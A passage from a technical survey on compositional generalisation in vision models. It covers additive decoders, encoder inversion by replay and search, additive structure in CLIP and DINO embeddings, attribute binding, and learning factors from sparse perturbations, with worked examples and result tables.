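Most of these results treat each object as a block, so they don't cover the combinations that models handled badly in the image tests. A square on the right, for example, is a new combination of shape and position in the same object. If shape and position belong to the same block, the theorems don't guarantee anything about unseen pairs of them. If they are separate blocks, an additive decoder would have to draw the square as the sum of an image for "square" and an image for "right", which isn't possible. Lachapelle and colleagues describe a trade-off in which smaller blocks give a stronger guarantee but allow fewer kinds of image.

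Discrete factors are a further difficulty because the theorems on additive decoders and interaction asymmetry both require an open region of factor values. A shape that can only be a square, an oval or a heart has no values in between, so it doesn't form such a region.

Occlusion is a form of concept interaction, so it violates additivity. Lachapelle and colleagues removed all pictures with occlusion from their two-dimensional dataset. They also point out that the usual decoders for object slots are not additive, since the masks that determine which slot controls each pixel depend on all the slots. Their theorem may help explain why models with these decoders separate objects, but it doesn't strictly apply to those models. Wiedemer and colleagues' approach can handle occlusion, as long as the model is given the rule for which object is in front.

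The $n = 2$ theorem covers a lamp whose light varies on a fixed surface but not, in general, a lamp shining on a moving object. Let $b$ be the lamp's brightness and let $m(p)$ be how much light a pixel reflects when the object is at position $p$. The pixel's brightness is the product $b \cdot m(p)$. Differentiating it once with respect to $b$ and twice with respect to $p$ gives $m''(p)$, which the theorem's condition requires to be zero. Reflected light would then have to change at a constant rate as the object moves, but it changes abruptly at a real object's edge. Type M independence also fails if the lamp affects every pixel, because those pixels include all the pixels that any object affects. If the whole image is a product of this kind, taking logarithms makes it additive, but ambient light or a second lamp would prevent this.

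The theorems on new combinations also assume a perfect fit to the training distribution, and Wiedemer and colleagues name error bounds as an open problem. This matters because a small error in a narrow region can become a hundred times larger at the missing corner, as the calculation of $c$ shows.

The problem a gap in the support causes depends on where the gap is. If it divides the training combinations into separate regions, a latent can represent one ball in one region and the other ball in another. Lachapelle and colleagues found that additive decoders scored lower when trained on disconnected supports.

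If some values of a factor never occur, the task is no longer compositional. Wiedemer and colleagues left out a range of horizontal positions for one shape, and the errors appeared exactly in that range. The drop to 0.895 in the earlier table looks mild only because most positions were still present. The theorems also don't apply beyond the range of the training data. In the worked example, knowing $c$ fixes the interaction term for any $a$ and $b$, but $f_1$ can be any smooth function, so its values between 0 and 1 don't constrain its value at 2.

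## Recovering factors from inputs outside the training data

An additive decoder trained on pictures of two balls can draw both balls in the upper half of the picture if it is given the right code. In perception, the encoder has to find that code from the picture. Ordinary training doesn't prepare the encoder for new combinations like this one, because the reconstruction loss compares a picture $x$ with $\hat f(\hat g(x))$, where $\hat g$ is the encoder and $\hat f$ the decoder, only for training pictures. The encoder has to undo the decoder on those pictures, but it can output anything on others without raising the loss.

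In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (2024), Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues tested the decoder and encoder separately. Each image contained two non-overlapping sprites, simple shapes that varied in position, size, colour and outline. The training combinations lay in a diagonal strip, so every setting of each sprite occurred but many pairs of settings did not. An additive decoder drew the missing pairs well when it was given the correct codes. When the codes came from the encoder instead, the error on missing pairs was large.

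### Training on recombined slots

Wiedemer and colleagues used the half that works to produce training pictures for the half that doesn't. They call the property they want compositional consistency, meaning that the encoder undoes the decoder on new combinations as well as familiar ones. Each training step adds the following:

1. Encode two training pictures, which gives two codes with one slot per object.
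2. Build a new code $z'$ by taking each slot at random from the first code or the second.
3. Decode $z'$. Because the decoder is additive, the picture should be right even if no training picture contained this pair of objects.
4. Encode the new picture and penalise the distance between the result and $z'$:

$$\|\hat g(\hat f(z')) - z'\|^2.$$

The encoder may return the slots in a different order, so an algorithm finds the best pairing before the loss compares them.

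An autoencoder with zero reconstruction loss and zero consistency loss provably recovers the objects in every combination of slot values that each appeared in training. The proof assumes that the decoder is additive and that, in the true process generating the images, each pixel responds to at most one object at a time. It also assumes that the set of training combinations is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its members, as a diagonal strip does.

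To see which changes matter, they modified Slot Attention, a common model, one step at a time. They first made its decoder additive by computing each slot's mask separately, then added the consistency loss. Finally, they replaced the slots' random starting values with fixed ones, because with random starts the same picture can produce different codes and the encoder can't reliably return $z'$. The table gives $R^2$ on unseen combinations, first for predicting the true slots from the inferred ones and then for reconstructing the picture. Every version scored 0.99 on familiar combinations.

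| Slot Attention | True slots | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Additive decoder, consistency loss | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Additive decoder, consistency loss, fixed start | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Repairing the decoder alone barely changed the scores, as expected if the encoder was what failed. The table doesn't include a version with the consistency loss and the original decoder, so we can't tell how much the later gains depend on additivity.

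### Why an encoder is harder to constrain

A more direct approach would be to restrict the encoder, as additivity restricts a decoder, and do without the decoder. Brady, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Generation is Required for Data-Efficient Perception*, argued that this is generally infeasible. The 2026 conference version, *Is Generation Required for Data-Efficient Perception?*, still calls it generally infeasible to impose the restriction on an encoder explicitly. But its abstract draws a milder conclusion, which the mathematics supports, that compositional generalisation "may be substantially easier" with a decoder.

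Take a picture with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and two latents, each in its own slot:

$$x_1 = z_1^2 + z_1 - z_2, \qquad x_2 = z_2 - z_1^2.$$

This decoder is additive, since no term contains both latents. To find the encoder, add the two equations, which gives $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$, and substitute:

$$z_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad z_2 = x_2 + (x_1 + x_2)^2.$$

Expanding the square produces the term $2x_1x_2$, so the encoder mixes the pixels even though the decoder does not mix latents from different slots. The decoder's mixed derivative with respect to any two such latents is zero. This rule refers only to the axes of the code, which the model's designer chooses, and it is the same for every picture. No such rule about pixels holds for the encoder, because another additive decoder would have an inverse with different mixed terms.

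The encoder's mixed derivative is still zero if one measures it along the two directions in which the latents move the picture, rather than along the pixel axes. Raising $z_2$ by one unit, for example, lowers the first pixel by 1 and raises the second by 1, which leaves $x_1 + x_2$ and its square unchanged. With as many pixels as latents, one can compute these directions from the encoder's first derivatives, and could then penalise an encoder whose mixed derivative along them is not zero.

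Real images have far more pixels than factors. If two latents determine a thousand pixels, the possible images form a two-dimensional sheet in a thousand-dimensional space. An encoder also assigns arbitrary codes to points off the sheet, and these affect its derivatives with respect to the pixels, so the constraint holds only along directions within the sheet. Near familiar images, one can estimate these directions by comparing similar examples. But the constraint has to hold for combinations that never occurred, where there are no examples to compare. Brady and colleagues therefore call the problem of imposing it ill-posed.

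### The cube condition

Their main theorem makes this precise. Let $d_z$ be the number of true latents and $d_x$ the number of pixel values, and suppose that

$$d_x \ge d_z^3.$$

*Interaction Asymmetry* permits decoders that consist of an additive decoder plus a limited set of products between slots. For any image, any second derivatives and almost any first derivatives, some decoder of this form has an inverse with exactly those derivatives at that image. A penalty on an encoder's first and second pixel derivatives at an image can therefore rule out practically no values without ruling out the correct encoder for some permitted process.

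The proof requires a direction for each latent in which that latent changes the picture, and the encoder's mixed derivatives along any two of these directions must vanish. It reserves a $d_z$-dimensional space of candidate directions for each latent, and every space already chosen imposes $d_z^2$ equations on the next. Directions for the last latent must therefore satisfy $d_z^2(d_z - 1)$ equations, and enough directions remain when there are $d_z^3$ pixel values. The proof then adjusts the curvature of each latent's own effect, which additivity leaves unconstrained, until the decoder and encoder match.

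The condition is easy to meet. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, enough for 53 true latents. The condition is also probably stricter than necessary, because counting unknowns and equations suggests that about $d_z(d_z+1)/2$ pixel values would usually be enough. Here $d_z$ is the number of factors behind the image, and the model may have more latents than that.

Brady and colleagues also considered building the restriction into the encoder's architecture. They proved, for equal numbers of pixels and latents, that a family of encoders is far too flexible if it contains the inverse of every additive decoder and the sum of any two of its members. Such a family can approximate any continuous function, so belonging to it constrains nothing. For instance, two additive decoders have these inverses:

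$$(x_1 - x_2^2,\; x_2) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (-x_1 - x_2^2,\; -x_2).$$

Their sum is $(-2x_2^2,\; 0)$, which is not the inverse of any decoder. Further sums of this kind yield every polynomial. The result covers linear readouts on fixed features and networks in the limit of infinite width, but a network of fixed finite size generally can't represent the sum of every two functions it can represent individually.

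The two theorems show that many encoders fit the training images equally well and that these two ways of excluding the bad ones don't work. Training may still produce a good encoder. For example, the Attribute Invariant Network of Camposampiero and colleagues did much better than a standard network on unseen combinations, although nothing guaranteed that it would.

### When concepts do not interact

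The outlook for encoders is better when each pixel responds to at most one slot at a time, the case $n = 0$ in the previous section. An encoder can then compute each slot from that slot's pixels and ignore the rest. This rule is still awkward to impose, because nobody knows beforehand which pixels belong to which slot, and the assignment changes when an object moves. But it gives a network a much simpler function to learn, which fits the success of Montero and colleagues' encoders with new pairs of floor and wall colours.

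Showing objects in separate pixels does not guarantee that an encoder can recover their factors outside the training data. In experiments by Wiedemer and colleagues, the sprites never overlapped, but the encoder still failed outside the diagonal strip used for training. The width of the training support may matter, because the two objects are closely correlated within a strip and an encoder can use either one to predict the other.

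### Search and replay

If the decoder is right and the encoder is not, one can find the code by inverting the decoder. Brady and colleagues did this in two ways. Gradient-based search works on one picture at a time, looking for the code whose decoded picture is closest to the real one:

$$z^* = \arg\min_{z} \|x - \hat f(z)\|^2.$$

The search starts from the encoder's output $\hat g(x)$, which may be wrong but is usually a better starting point than a random code. It decodes this guess, measures the error, and calculates how the error would change with each latent. It then moves the latents slightly in the direction that reduces the error, keeping the networks fixed.

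In the two-pixel decoder above, the code (1, 2) produces the picture (0, 1). If the encoder wrongly outputs (0.5, 2), the decoder produces (−1.25, 1.75), with a squared error of 2.13. One gradient step of size 0.05 changes the code to (0.825, 1.8) and reduces the error to 0.10. The step moves the second latent slightly away from its correct value, but further steps bring both latents to (1, 2), the only code with no error. This small decoder has no other point where the search could get stuck. A neural network that generates photographs may have such points, so the starting guess matters.

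Generative replay recombines slots, decodes them into pictures and trains the encoder to recover the slots, as in compositional consistency. Here it comes after the autoencoder has finished its ordinary training. Replay requires extra training only once, after which the encoder needs a single pass per picture. Search needs hundreds of decoding steps for every new picture, but it works on the actual picture and can correct errors that remain after replay.

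Replay and search both depend on the decoder. If the decoder renders a penguin in the desert badly, replay trains the encoder on bad images, and search may return a wrong code because it matches the pixels best.

### Animals in new settings

Brady and colleagues used PUG: Animals, a set of 43,520 images made with a video game engine. The images show animals from 32 categories on one of 10 backgrounds. Each animal is in one of four positions and has one of five textures, including blue, grass and stone. Three splits each held out a different kind of combination. The last column shows how accurate encoders trained from scratch were on unseen combinations.

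| Split | What is new | Familiar images | Unseen images | Accuracy on unseen images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Animal with background | 11,520 | 32,000 | Poor |
| Texture | Animal with texture | 27,520 | 16,000 | Generally higher than for backgrounds |
| Object | Animal with animal | 21,760 | 21,760 | Near perfect |

Accuracy on familiar combinations was about 99.8%, so the failures come from the new combinations. Each encoder passed the image through a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, and then gathered the results into three slots. Some encoders learned from labels, while others learned without labels as part of a VAE whose decoder had the attention penalty from *Interaction Asymmetry*. For the unsupervised models, a linear readout trained on familiar images predicted the animal or background in each slot.

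The order of the three splits by accuracy fits the theory. Pairs of animals are close to the case without interaction because the animals never hide one another. The other two splits involve interaction, since an animal covers part of its background, and its texture and shape determine the same pixels. But the background split also leaves only 26% of the images for training, compared with 63% for texture and 50% for pairs of animals, so some of the difference in accuracy may be due to the amount and variety of training data.

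Replay raised accuracy on unseen backgrounds for every vision transformer tested, and search raised it further. This is some evidence that a decoder trained with the attention penalty can draw new combinations, a question *Interaction Asymmetry* left open, because replay would hardly have helped if the decoded pictures had been badly wrong. Replay required no new images, but it did require a lot of additional computation. It ran for 15,000 steps with batches of 64 recombined codes, or 960,000 codes in all, more than 80 times the number of familiar images.

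Replay was not possible for textures because each slot describes a whole object or background. An animal and its texture share a slot, so shuffling slots can't produce a blue elephant from a grey elephant and a blue penguin. Search improved accuracy on textures because it can change part of a slot. The theory doesn't explain this improvement, since it covers new combinations of familiar slots and a blue elephant is a new value within one slot.

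The search took 300 or 500 steps per picture for backgrounds and 700 for textures. Besides the reconstruction error, Brady and colleagues used a term that favours codes for which the linear readout makes a confident prediction, to keep the search among slot values like those in training. The readout was trained on labels, so some of the improvement may come from the labels rather than from inverting the decoder.

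The scenes are also much simpler than photographs. Each has a background and at most two animals, and the categories form a grid, so shuffled slots still make a valid scene. In more varied scenes, random shuffling could combine two backgrounds and no object, a problem Wiedemer and colleagues had already raised. Brady and colleagues name scaling to harder settings as an open problem.

### Large-scale pretraining

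Besides inverting a decoder, Brady and colleagues improved accuracy on unseen combinations by starting the encoder from vision transformers that other groups had pretrained. The unsupervised models DINOv1 and I-JEPA, pretrained on ImageNet's roughly one million images, still did poorly on new backgrounds. Models pretrained on much larger collections, such as DINOv2 and SigLIP2, generally did better. The results for textures showed the same trend, but it was weaker. The 2025 abstract also listed added supervision as a way to improve encoders, but the 2026 abstract mentions only pretraining.

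These encoders had no special structure for recombining concepts and did not invert a decoder on the new images, so their success counts against the title of the 2025 version. Brady and colleagues reply that this success depends on data in which concepts appear often and in many contexts, whereas children learn from far fewer examples, mostly in the same few places. Their claim is about data efficiency, and the comparison favours the decoder on that point, but it doesn't show how the pretrained models succeed. A web-scale collection may well contain penguins on sand, in zoos and on plain backgrounds. If so, a combination missing from the PUG training set is not new to the encoder.

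## Factor structure in large pretrained vision models

The pretrained encoders that did well on new backgrounds in Brady and colleagues' experiments had no term in their training loss for separating factors. CLIP is trained on captioned pictures to bring the vector for each picture closer to the vector for its caption. SigLIP does much the same with a different loss, and the DINO models learn from pictures alone. All of them turn a picture into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers or more. A factor could have its own direction in the space of embeddings even if no single number corresponds to it. The arguments against guarantees for encoders don't rule this out, so the question is whether such directions exist and still work for new combinations.

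### Embeddings as sums

An embedding is linearly factored if it is a sum of vectors, one for each concept value in the picture. Here a concept is a generative factor with a list of possible values, such as colour with the values red and blue. Each value's vector must stay the same when the other concepts change, so "red" has the same vector whatever the shape.

Averaging recovers these vectors. Take four pictures with invented two-number embeddings:

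| | Heart | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | (4, 2) | (2, 4) | (3, 3) |
| Blue | (2, 0) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| Average | (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |

Averaging over both shapes cancels their effect, so the red average differs from the overall average only because of colour. The vector for red is therefore (3, 3) − (2, 2) = (1, 1), and the vector for heart is (3, 1) − (2, 2) = (1, −1). Adding both to the overall average gives (4, 2), the embedding of the red heart. The vectors for blue and square are the negatives of those for red and heart, and all four sums exactly match the original embeddings.

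Both numbers in this embedding change with colour and with shape, so it is entangled by the standards of the first section. But the colour and shape directions are perpendicular, so rotating the axes by 45 degrees would give each factor its own latent. Linear factorisation with perpendicular directions is therefore close to disentanglement, except that the directions need not line up with the axes. It is also compact, because the embeddings for all million combinations of six concepts with ten values each can be built from only 60 vectors.

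### What reliable transfer requires

In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) ask what an encoder's embeddings must look like if the encoder supports new combinations of concepts. The encoder stays fixed, and a linear probe for each concept reads that concept's value from the embedding. With CLIP, the text encoder can supply the probe, because its vector for "a photo of a cat" can serve as the weights of a cat detector.

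They set three requirements:

- **Divisibility:** for every combination of values, some region of the embedding space makes the probes output that combination.
- **Transferability:** after training on any permitted set of combinations, the probes name every concept correctly in all combinations.
- **Stability:** probes trained on different permitted sets assign the same probabilities to every picture.

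Transferability implies divisibility. The main theorem covers binary concepts and probes trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy loss. For $k$ concepts, it allows two kinds of training set. One is any set of $2^{k-1} + 1$ combinations, just over half of the total. The other has $k + 1$ combinations: a starting picture and, for each concept, a picture in which only that concept differs. Under either rule, the three requirements imply that the embeddings are exact sums of one vector per concept, with perpendicular directions for different concepts.

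The proof uses the known result that, in this kind of training, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin whenever a linear boundary can separate two groups. This boundary crosses the shortest line between the groups at its midpoint. Uselis and colleagues scale the classifier so that the nearest examples score +1 and −1. Stability means that the boundary is the same for every permitted training set. Each red picture is the only red example in some permitted set, so it must be the nearest one on its side and score exactly +1 for colour. By the same argument, each blue picture scores −1, whatever its shape.

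The shortest line between the red and blue groups therefore joins the embeddings of two pictures that differ only in colour. This line has the same direction and length wherever it starts, so going from blue to red always adds the same vector, which makes the embeddings additive. Changing the shape never alters the colour score, so the shape direction must be perpendicular to the colour direction.

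Conversely, if the embeddings of two-valued concepts are additive and the directions are perpendicular, probes trained on either kind of set will transfer correctly and agree with each other.

A separate result shows that an embedding needs at least $k$ dimensions for linear probes to read $k$ concepts correctly in every combination. For example, three concepts with two values each have eight combinations, but three straight lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so two dimensions are too few. The minimum doesn't depend on the number of values per concept, because a concept's values can lie along one direction with parallel boundaries between them. It doesn't depend on stability either. In experiments on synthetic data, ordinary cross-entropy training came closest to the minimum, while training with a separate yes-or-no loss for each value typically needed about $2k$ dimensions.

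### How much rests on stability

The example with four pictures shows what stability adds. If the red heart moves from (4, 2) to (5, 2) and the others stay in place, the embeddings are no longer an exact sum, because the positions of the other three would still require the red heart to be at (4, 2). With two concepts, any three of the four pictures form a permitted training set. For each of these four sets, the widest-margin probes still classify the colour and shape of all four pictures correctly, so transferability holds.

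But the probes no longer give the same probabilities. If the red heart is missing from training, the colour probe outputs "red" when the two numbers add up to more than 4. If the red square is missing instead, it outputs "red" when three times the first number plus twice the second exceeds 12.5. Both rules classify every picture correctly, and only stability excludes this arrangement. The theorem therefore doesn't show that correct answers on all new combinations require exact additivity.

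Transferability limits the distortion in this example. If the first number for the red heart rises above about 5.46, one of the four training sets produces a probe that gets a picture wrong. Uselis and colleagues give more extreme counterexamples, in which linear probes can classify every combination correctly although a sum explains as little as 32% of the variance in the embeddings. These counterexamples require only that suitable probes exist, which is a weaker condition than being able to learn them from any permitted training set. The practical question, between these two cases, is how close to additive an embedding must be when its probes transfer well and roughly agree. Uselis and colleagues call exact stability an idealisation and leave approximate versions to future work.

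The theorem also assumes that the probes are retrained on many different training sets while the encoder stays the same. In practice, developers train an encoder once on a single dataset. The result therefore describes a target for embeddings but doesn't imply that ordinary pretraining will reach it.

### Measuring pretrained encoders

To see how close current models come, Uselis and colleagues tested several generations of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO encoders on three image sets with known factors. They used a coloured version of dSprites with six concepts, real photographs from MPI3D with seven, and game-engine pictures of animals with four (68 animals, 64 backgrounds, three sizes and three textures). Many of these concepts have more than two values, which the theorem doesn't cover, so the measurements test a natural extension of it.

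They found the vectors by averaging, as in the table above, and calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in the embeddings that the sums explain. They first kept only the directions that the linear probes use, because embeddings contain much besides the listed concepts. They also whitened the embeddings, rescaling them so that every direction has the same variance. Without whitening, one strong concept can keep $R^2$ high even when the embeddings contain no information about another. In an artificial example with no information about the second concept, $R^2$ was 0.991 before whitening and 0.564 after.

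The real encoders had a whitened $R^2$ between 0.4 and 0.6. An encoder with random weights scored between 0.12 and 0.42, depending on the image set, and every pretrained model scored above this baseline. The sums therefore capture part of the structure but leave much unexplained. A score around 0.5 is hard to interpret, because the artificial example shows that it need not mean every concept is partly additive. No small group of directions accounted for most of the unexplained part.

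The directions for different concepts were nearly perpendicular. Uselis and colleagues measured this with the absolute cosine, which is 0 for perpendicular directions and 1 for parallel ones. It averaged about 0.09 to 0.12 between different concepts, compared with 0.32 for the random encoder, and about 0.53 to 0.55 between values of the same concept. The averages between different concepts are low but not negligible, since two random directions in 768 dimensions, the size of a common CLIP embedding, would average only about 0.03.

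Ordered concepts also took up few dimensions. The six sizes in dSprites lay almost on a line, and the rotations formed a smooth curve in two dimensions. Concepts with unordered values, such as the kind of animal, took up more dimensions.

### Does additivity go with better generalisation?

To compare $R^2$ with accuracy, Uselis and colleagues trained one linear probe per concept on a random 10% of the combinations and tested the probes on combinations left out of training. They kept the better of two learning rates and averaged accuracy over the concepts. On all three image sets, encoders with a higher $R^2$ were more accurate on the unseen combinations, and the random encoder was the worst on both measures. An appendix mentions probes trained on 90% of the combinations instead, but the correlation held at every training share they tried, from 0.1% to 99.9%. The correlation flattened on dSprites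 and MPI3D when nearly all the models were close to perfect.

Training on a random tenth of the combinations makes for an easy test on dSprites, for the same reason as in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. Each pair of a shape and a horizontal position occurs in 6,000 of the 180,000 combinations, so about 600 of them should be in the training set. The animal pictures are a harder test because each pair of an animal and a background occurs in only nine combinations, and a random tenth misses all nine about 39% of the time. Many test pictures therefore contain a pair of values that never occurred together in the probes' training data, though the encoder's pretraining data may have included similar pictures.

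Uselis and colleagues also took the probes from the text encoders, so they did not need to train any. They did this for the animal pictures and for ImageNet-AO, in which each picture is described by an adjective and a noun. Both sets were released after the CLIP models and contain many combinations that are unlikely to appear in captions. Here too, $R^2$ correlated with accuracy.

The encoders also differ in size, training data and objective, so this correlation, like those in the robot studies, doesn't establish cause. Abbasi, Rohban and Baghshah (2024) had earlier found that CLIP models with higher disentanglement scores, including DCI, were more accurate on ImageNet-AO, but that correlation has the same limitation. Uselis and colleagues also object that Abbasi and colleagues estimated the adjective and noun parts of the embedding by encoding adjectives and nouns in isolation, which assumes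 that the embedding is already a sum over words.

### More pictures or more combinations

If additive structure helps, it matters what kind of training data produces it. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) separated the number of training pictures from the number of concept combinations those pictures cover. They trained a standard network, ResNet-50, from scratch to name two concepts in pictures of single objects, such as the colour and identity of a digit. They chose the best version of each model by its test-set accuracy, so their results are somewhat optimistic.

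When each concept had three values and training covered six of the nine combinations, accuracy was close to 100% on those six but fell sharply on the other three. Accuracy on digit recognition dropped by about 78%. In each image set, accuracy on at least one concept fell much less. For rotation in one set of shapes, it fell by only 3%.

They then increased the number of pictures fourfold or more while keeping the combinations fixed. The drop on unseen combinations stayed between 60% and 80%. This was a harsh test of scale because each value of one factor appeared with only one value of the other. If every 3 is red and every red digit is a 3, a network can name the colour by recognising the digit, and more pictures of red 3s won't correct this. The result shows that more pictures can't replace missing combinations, but it doesn't show how much they help when the combinations overlap.

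Adding combinations did help, and the networks went through three phases:

| Share of combinations in training | What the features contained | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10% | Probes couldn't read the concepts reliably | Close to guessing |
| 25% to 75% | Probes could read every concept; additive structure began to appear | 60% to 80% |
| Above 75% | Sums explained over 80% of the variation | Above 90% on most image sets |

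The middle phase matters because the probes in this test trained on examples of all combinations. A concept that such probes read perfectly can still lead to errors when some combinations are missing. A network needs three quarters of the grid to reach the last phase, which leaves few combinations to generalise to. This phase is also hard to reach with real data. In LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned pictures, most pairings of common nouns and adjectives never occur, and "melted apple" is among those that are rare or missing.

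Pretrained encoders need fewer combinations of concept values. Uselis and colleagues took frozen CLIP and DINO models, estimated a vector for each value from two combinations, and used the vectors to classify the remaining combinations. In every image set, the best model exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one concept. CLIP was best on colour, and DINOv2 was best on shape, size and rotation. No model was perfect throughout, as it would be if its embeddings were exactly additive. More flexible probes also beat networks trained from scratch, but the probes' accuracy still rose as they received more combinations.

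Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, conclude that enlarging the data and the model is enough for standard networks to generalise over tasks with a compositional structure, provided the training distribution covers the space of tasks sufficiently. The 2025 experiment on picture numbers was designed to break that condition, so its apparently opposite result is compatible with theirs. The first version of the paper by Redhardt and colleagues had the stronger title *Scale leads to compositional generalization*.

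Redhardt and colleagues also found that when networks generalise successfully, a linear readout can recover the parts of a task from their hidden activations. They report that how well the parts can be recovered correlates with the failures of text-to-image models to combine known concepts. This agrees with the results on vision encoders, where readable parts and successful recombination tend to occur together, although the middle phase in the table above shows that parts can be readable without much successful recombination.

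### Which attribute belongs to which object

Almost all these measurements used pictures with one main object, so a probe that finds "red" and another that finds "square" have necessarily described the same thing. With two objects this is no longer true. Compare a picture of a red square and a blue circle with a picture of a blue square and a red circle. If the embedding is a sum of one vector for each value present, both pictures get

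$$u_{\text{red}} + u_{\text{blue}} + u_{\text{square}} + u_{\text{circle}}.$$

Probes for all four values would be correct on both pictures, but nothing in the embedding could distinguish the two pictures. The embedding lacks attribute binding, the link between each attribute and its object. High probe accuracy can't show that an encoder captures this link, because the probes don't test which object is red.

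Storing pairs instead of single values preserves the link. Let the rows of a grid stand for red and blue and the columns for square and circle, with a 1 for each object in the picture. The two pictures become

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two grids differ but have the same row totals and the same column totals, so a readout that uses only the totals gives the same colours and shapes for both.

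An additive embedding could also keep the link between colour and shape if it treated "colour of the square" and "colour of the circle" as separate concepts. But red would then have a different vector for each shape, so what a model learned about red squares wouldn't automatically apply to red circles. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that a list of concept values doesn't capture which attributes belong to which objects or how objects relate. In their example, probes for "cat" and "person" should respond both to a cat on a person and to a person on a cat.

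Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) argue in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but not Uni-Modally* that CLIP loses track of which attributes belong to which objects when it matches pictures with text. There is evidence that the picture embedding alone keeps attributes tied to objects. A failed match with a caption may therefore come from the text embedding or from how the text and picture embeddings are aligned.

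Object slots are a more direct solution, because each object's attributes share a block. The evidence that they improve compositional generalisation is less clear. Uselis and colleagues describe the findings on disentangled and object-based codes as often mixed or limited, citing *Are Object-Centric Representations Better at Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) among other studies.

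### Recovering what changed and where

Vision transformers also produce a vector for each patch of a picture, and these vectors together keep more information about location than a single embedding. In *Support×Operation Factorization*, Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested whether patch vectors can link a change to its location. They edited one region of a picture, passed the original and edited versions through a frozen DINOv3 or SigLIP2 encoder, and subtracted one set of patch vectors from the other.

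Combining three regions with three edits (a new hue, inverted colours and added stripes) gave nine pairs. A readout trained on eight pairs had to identify the ninth. If striped walls were held out, for example, the training data still contained striped floors and walls with other edits.

The readout keeps the two questions apart. It assigns patches to three region slots and adds up the amount of change in each, which gives $A_s$ for region $s$. It then rescales the change so that its size no longer matters and estimates the probability $\pi_{s,o}$ that the edit in that region was $o$. The score for the pair is the product,

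$$E_{s,o} = A_s\,\pi_{s,o}.$$

In one version, the training labels gave each pair's position in the grid of regions and edits. In the other, the readout received only eight arbitrary labels and the grid's size, and had to infer the arrangement. Accuracy on the missing pair is averaged over all nine choices of that pair, and guessing would give 0.11. COCO is a collection of everyday photographs, and MuJoCo is a physics simulator that Wang and colleagues used to render simple scenes.

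| Pictures | Encoder | Grid known | Grid learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | DINOv3 | 0.874 | 0.769 |
| COCO | DINOv3 | 0.799 | 0.762 |
| COCO | SigLIP2 | 0.826 | 0.751 |
| MuJoCo | DINOv3 | 0.452 | 0.569 |
| MuJoCo | SigLIP2 | 0.476 | 0.484 |

More ordinary probes failed on the missing pairs even with separate labels for region and edit. On COCO, a small neural network scored 0.049 and an attention-based probe scored 0.117. The structure of the readout accounts for much of the success, because the same readout with a known grid scored 0.573 on a random encoder and 0.503 on raw pixels. Pretraining raised the COCO score from 0.573 to 0.799.

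Scores also depend on how the evaluation matches slots to edits, which it has to do because a readout that learns the grid can number its slots in any order. If two edits are allowed to share a slot, the readout can get credit for both without distinguishing them, which Wang and colleagues call operation laundering. On MuJoCo with DINOv3, the score fell from 0.790 when sharing was allowed to 0.569 when each edit needed its own slot.

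The MuJoCo failures were concentrated in two of the edits, hue and inversion. With DINOv3 and a known grid, the readout identified missing stripe pairs at least 99% of the time, but missing hue pairs only 9% to 28% of the time, and it did similarly poorly on inversion. The stripes were overlaid on the finished picture, whereas the other two edits changed the object's material before the simulator rendered the scene again. Wang and colleagues suggest that changes of material leave less distinctive traces in the patch vectors, but their experiments can't separate this from other causes. All the tests also supplied the picture from before the edit. A single photograph of a red square and a blue circle comes with no earlier picture to compare it with, so success in these tests doesn't establish that the encoder has bound the colours to the right shapes.

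## Learning factors from actions that change only a few of them

Wang and colleagues compared pictures before and after an edit, using encoders that other groups had trained. Such comparisons can also help train an encoder, because they can rule out rotated codes that fit single pictures equally well.

Let the two factors $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the horizontal positions of a cup and a spoon. Rotating the code by 45 degrees, as in the first section, gives the latents $u_1 = (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $u_2 = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Three actions change the two codes as follows:

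| Action | Change in the true code | Change in the rotated code |
|---|---|---|
| Push the cup | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Push the spoon | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Push both equally | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

Training on separate pushes of the cup and the spoon, with a penalty for changing more latents, rules out the rotated code. The penalty can be the number of latents that change or the sum of their absolute changes, which is 1 in the true code and 1.41 in the rotated one. The sum of squared changes wouldn't help, because it is 1 in both.

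The last row shows the limit of this approach. If the cup and spoon sit on a tray and always move together, the rotated code is the sparser one, because its first latent, the gap between the objects, never changes and only its second latent follows the tray. If every action instead moves both objects in varying proportions, such as (1, 0.5), (0.2, 1) and (−0.7, 0.4), no linear code makes all three changes sparse, so sparsity can't be used to choose one mixture of the two positions over another. The learner can still separate the two latents, as a block, from the position of a lamp that other actions move, but it can't recover the two factors inside the block.

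### Sparse perturbations

Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, in *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (2022), turned this preference into a guarantee. Their method uses a picture $x$ of a scene and further pictures $\tilde x_k$ of the same scene after different actions, each of which adds an unknown amount $\delta_k$ to the factors. It trains the encoder $f$ together with a guess $\delta'_k$ for each action by minimising

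$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(\tilde x_k) - f(x) - \delta'_k\|^2.$$

Training uses no decoder and no reconstruction loss. An encoder that maps every picture to zero would make the training loss zero, so the guesses must span all the dimensions of the code.

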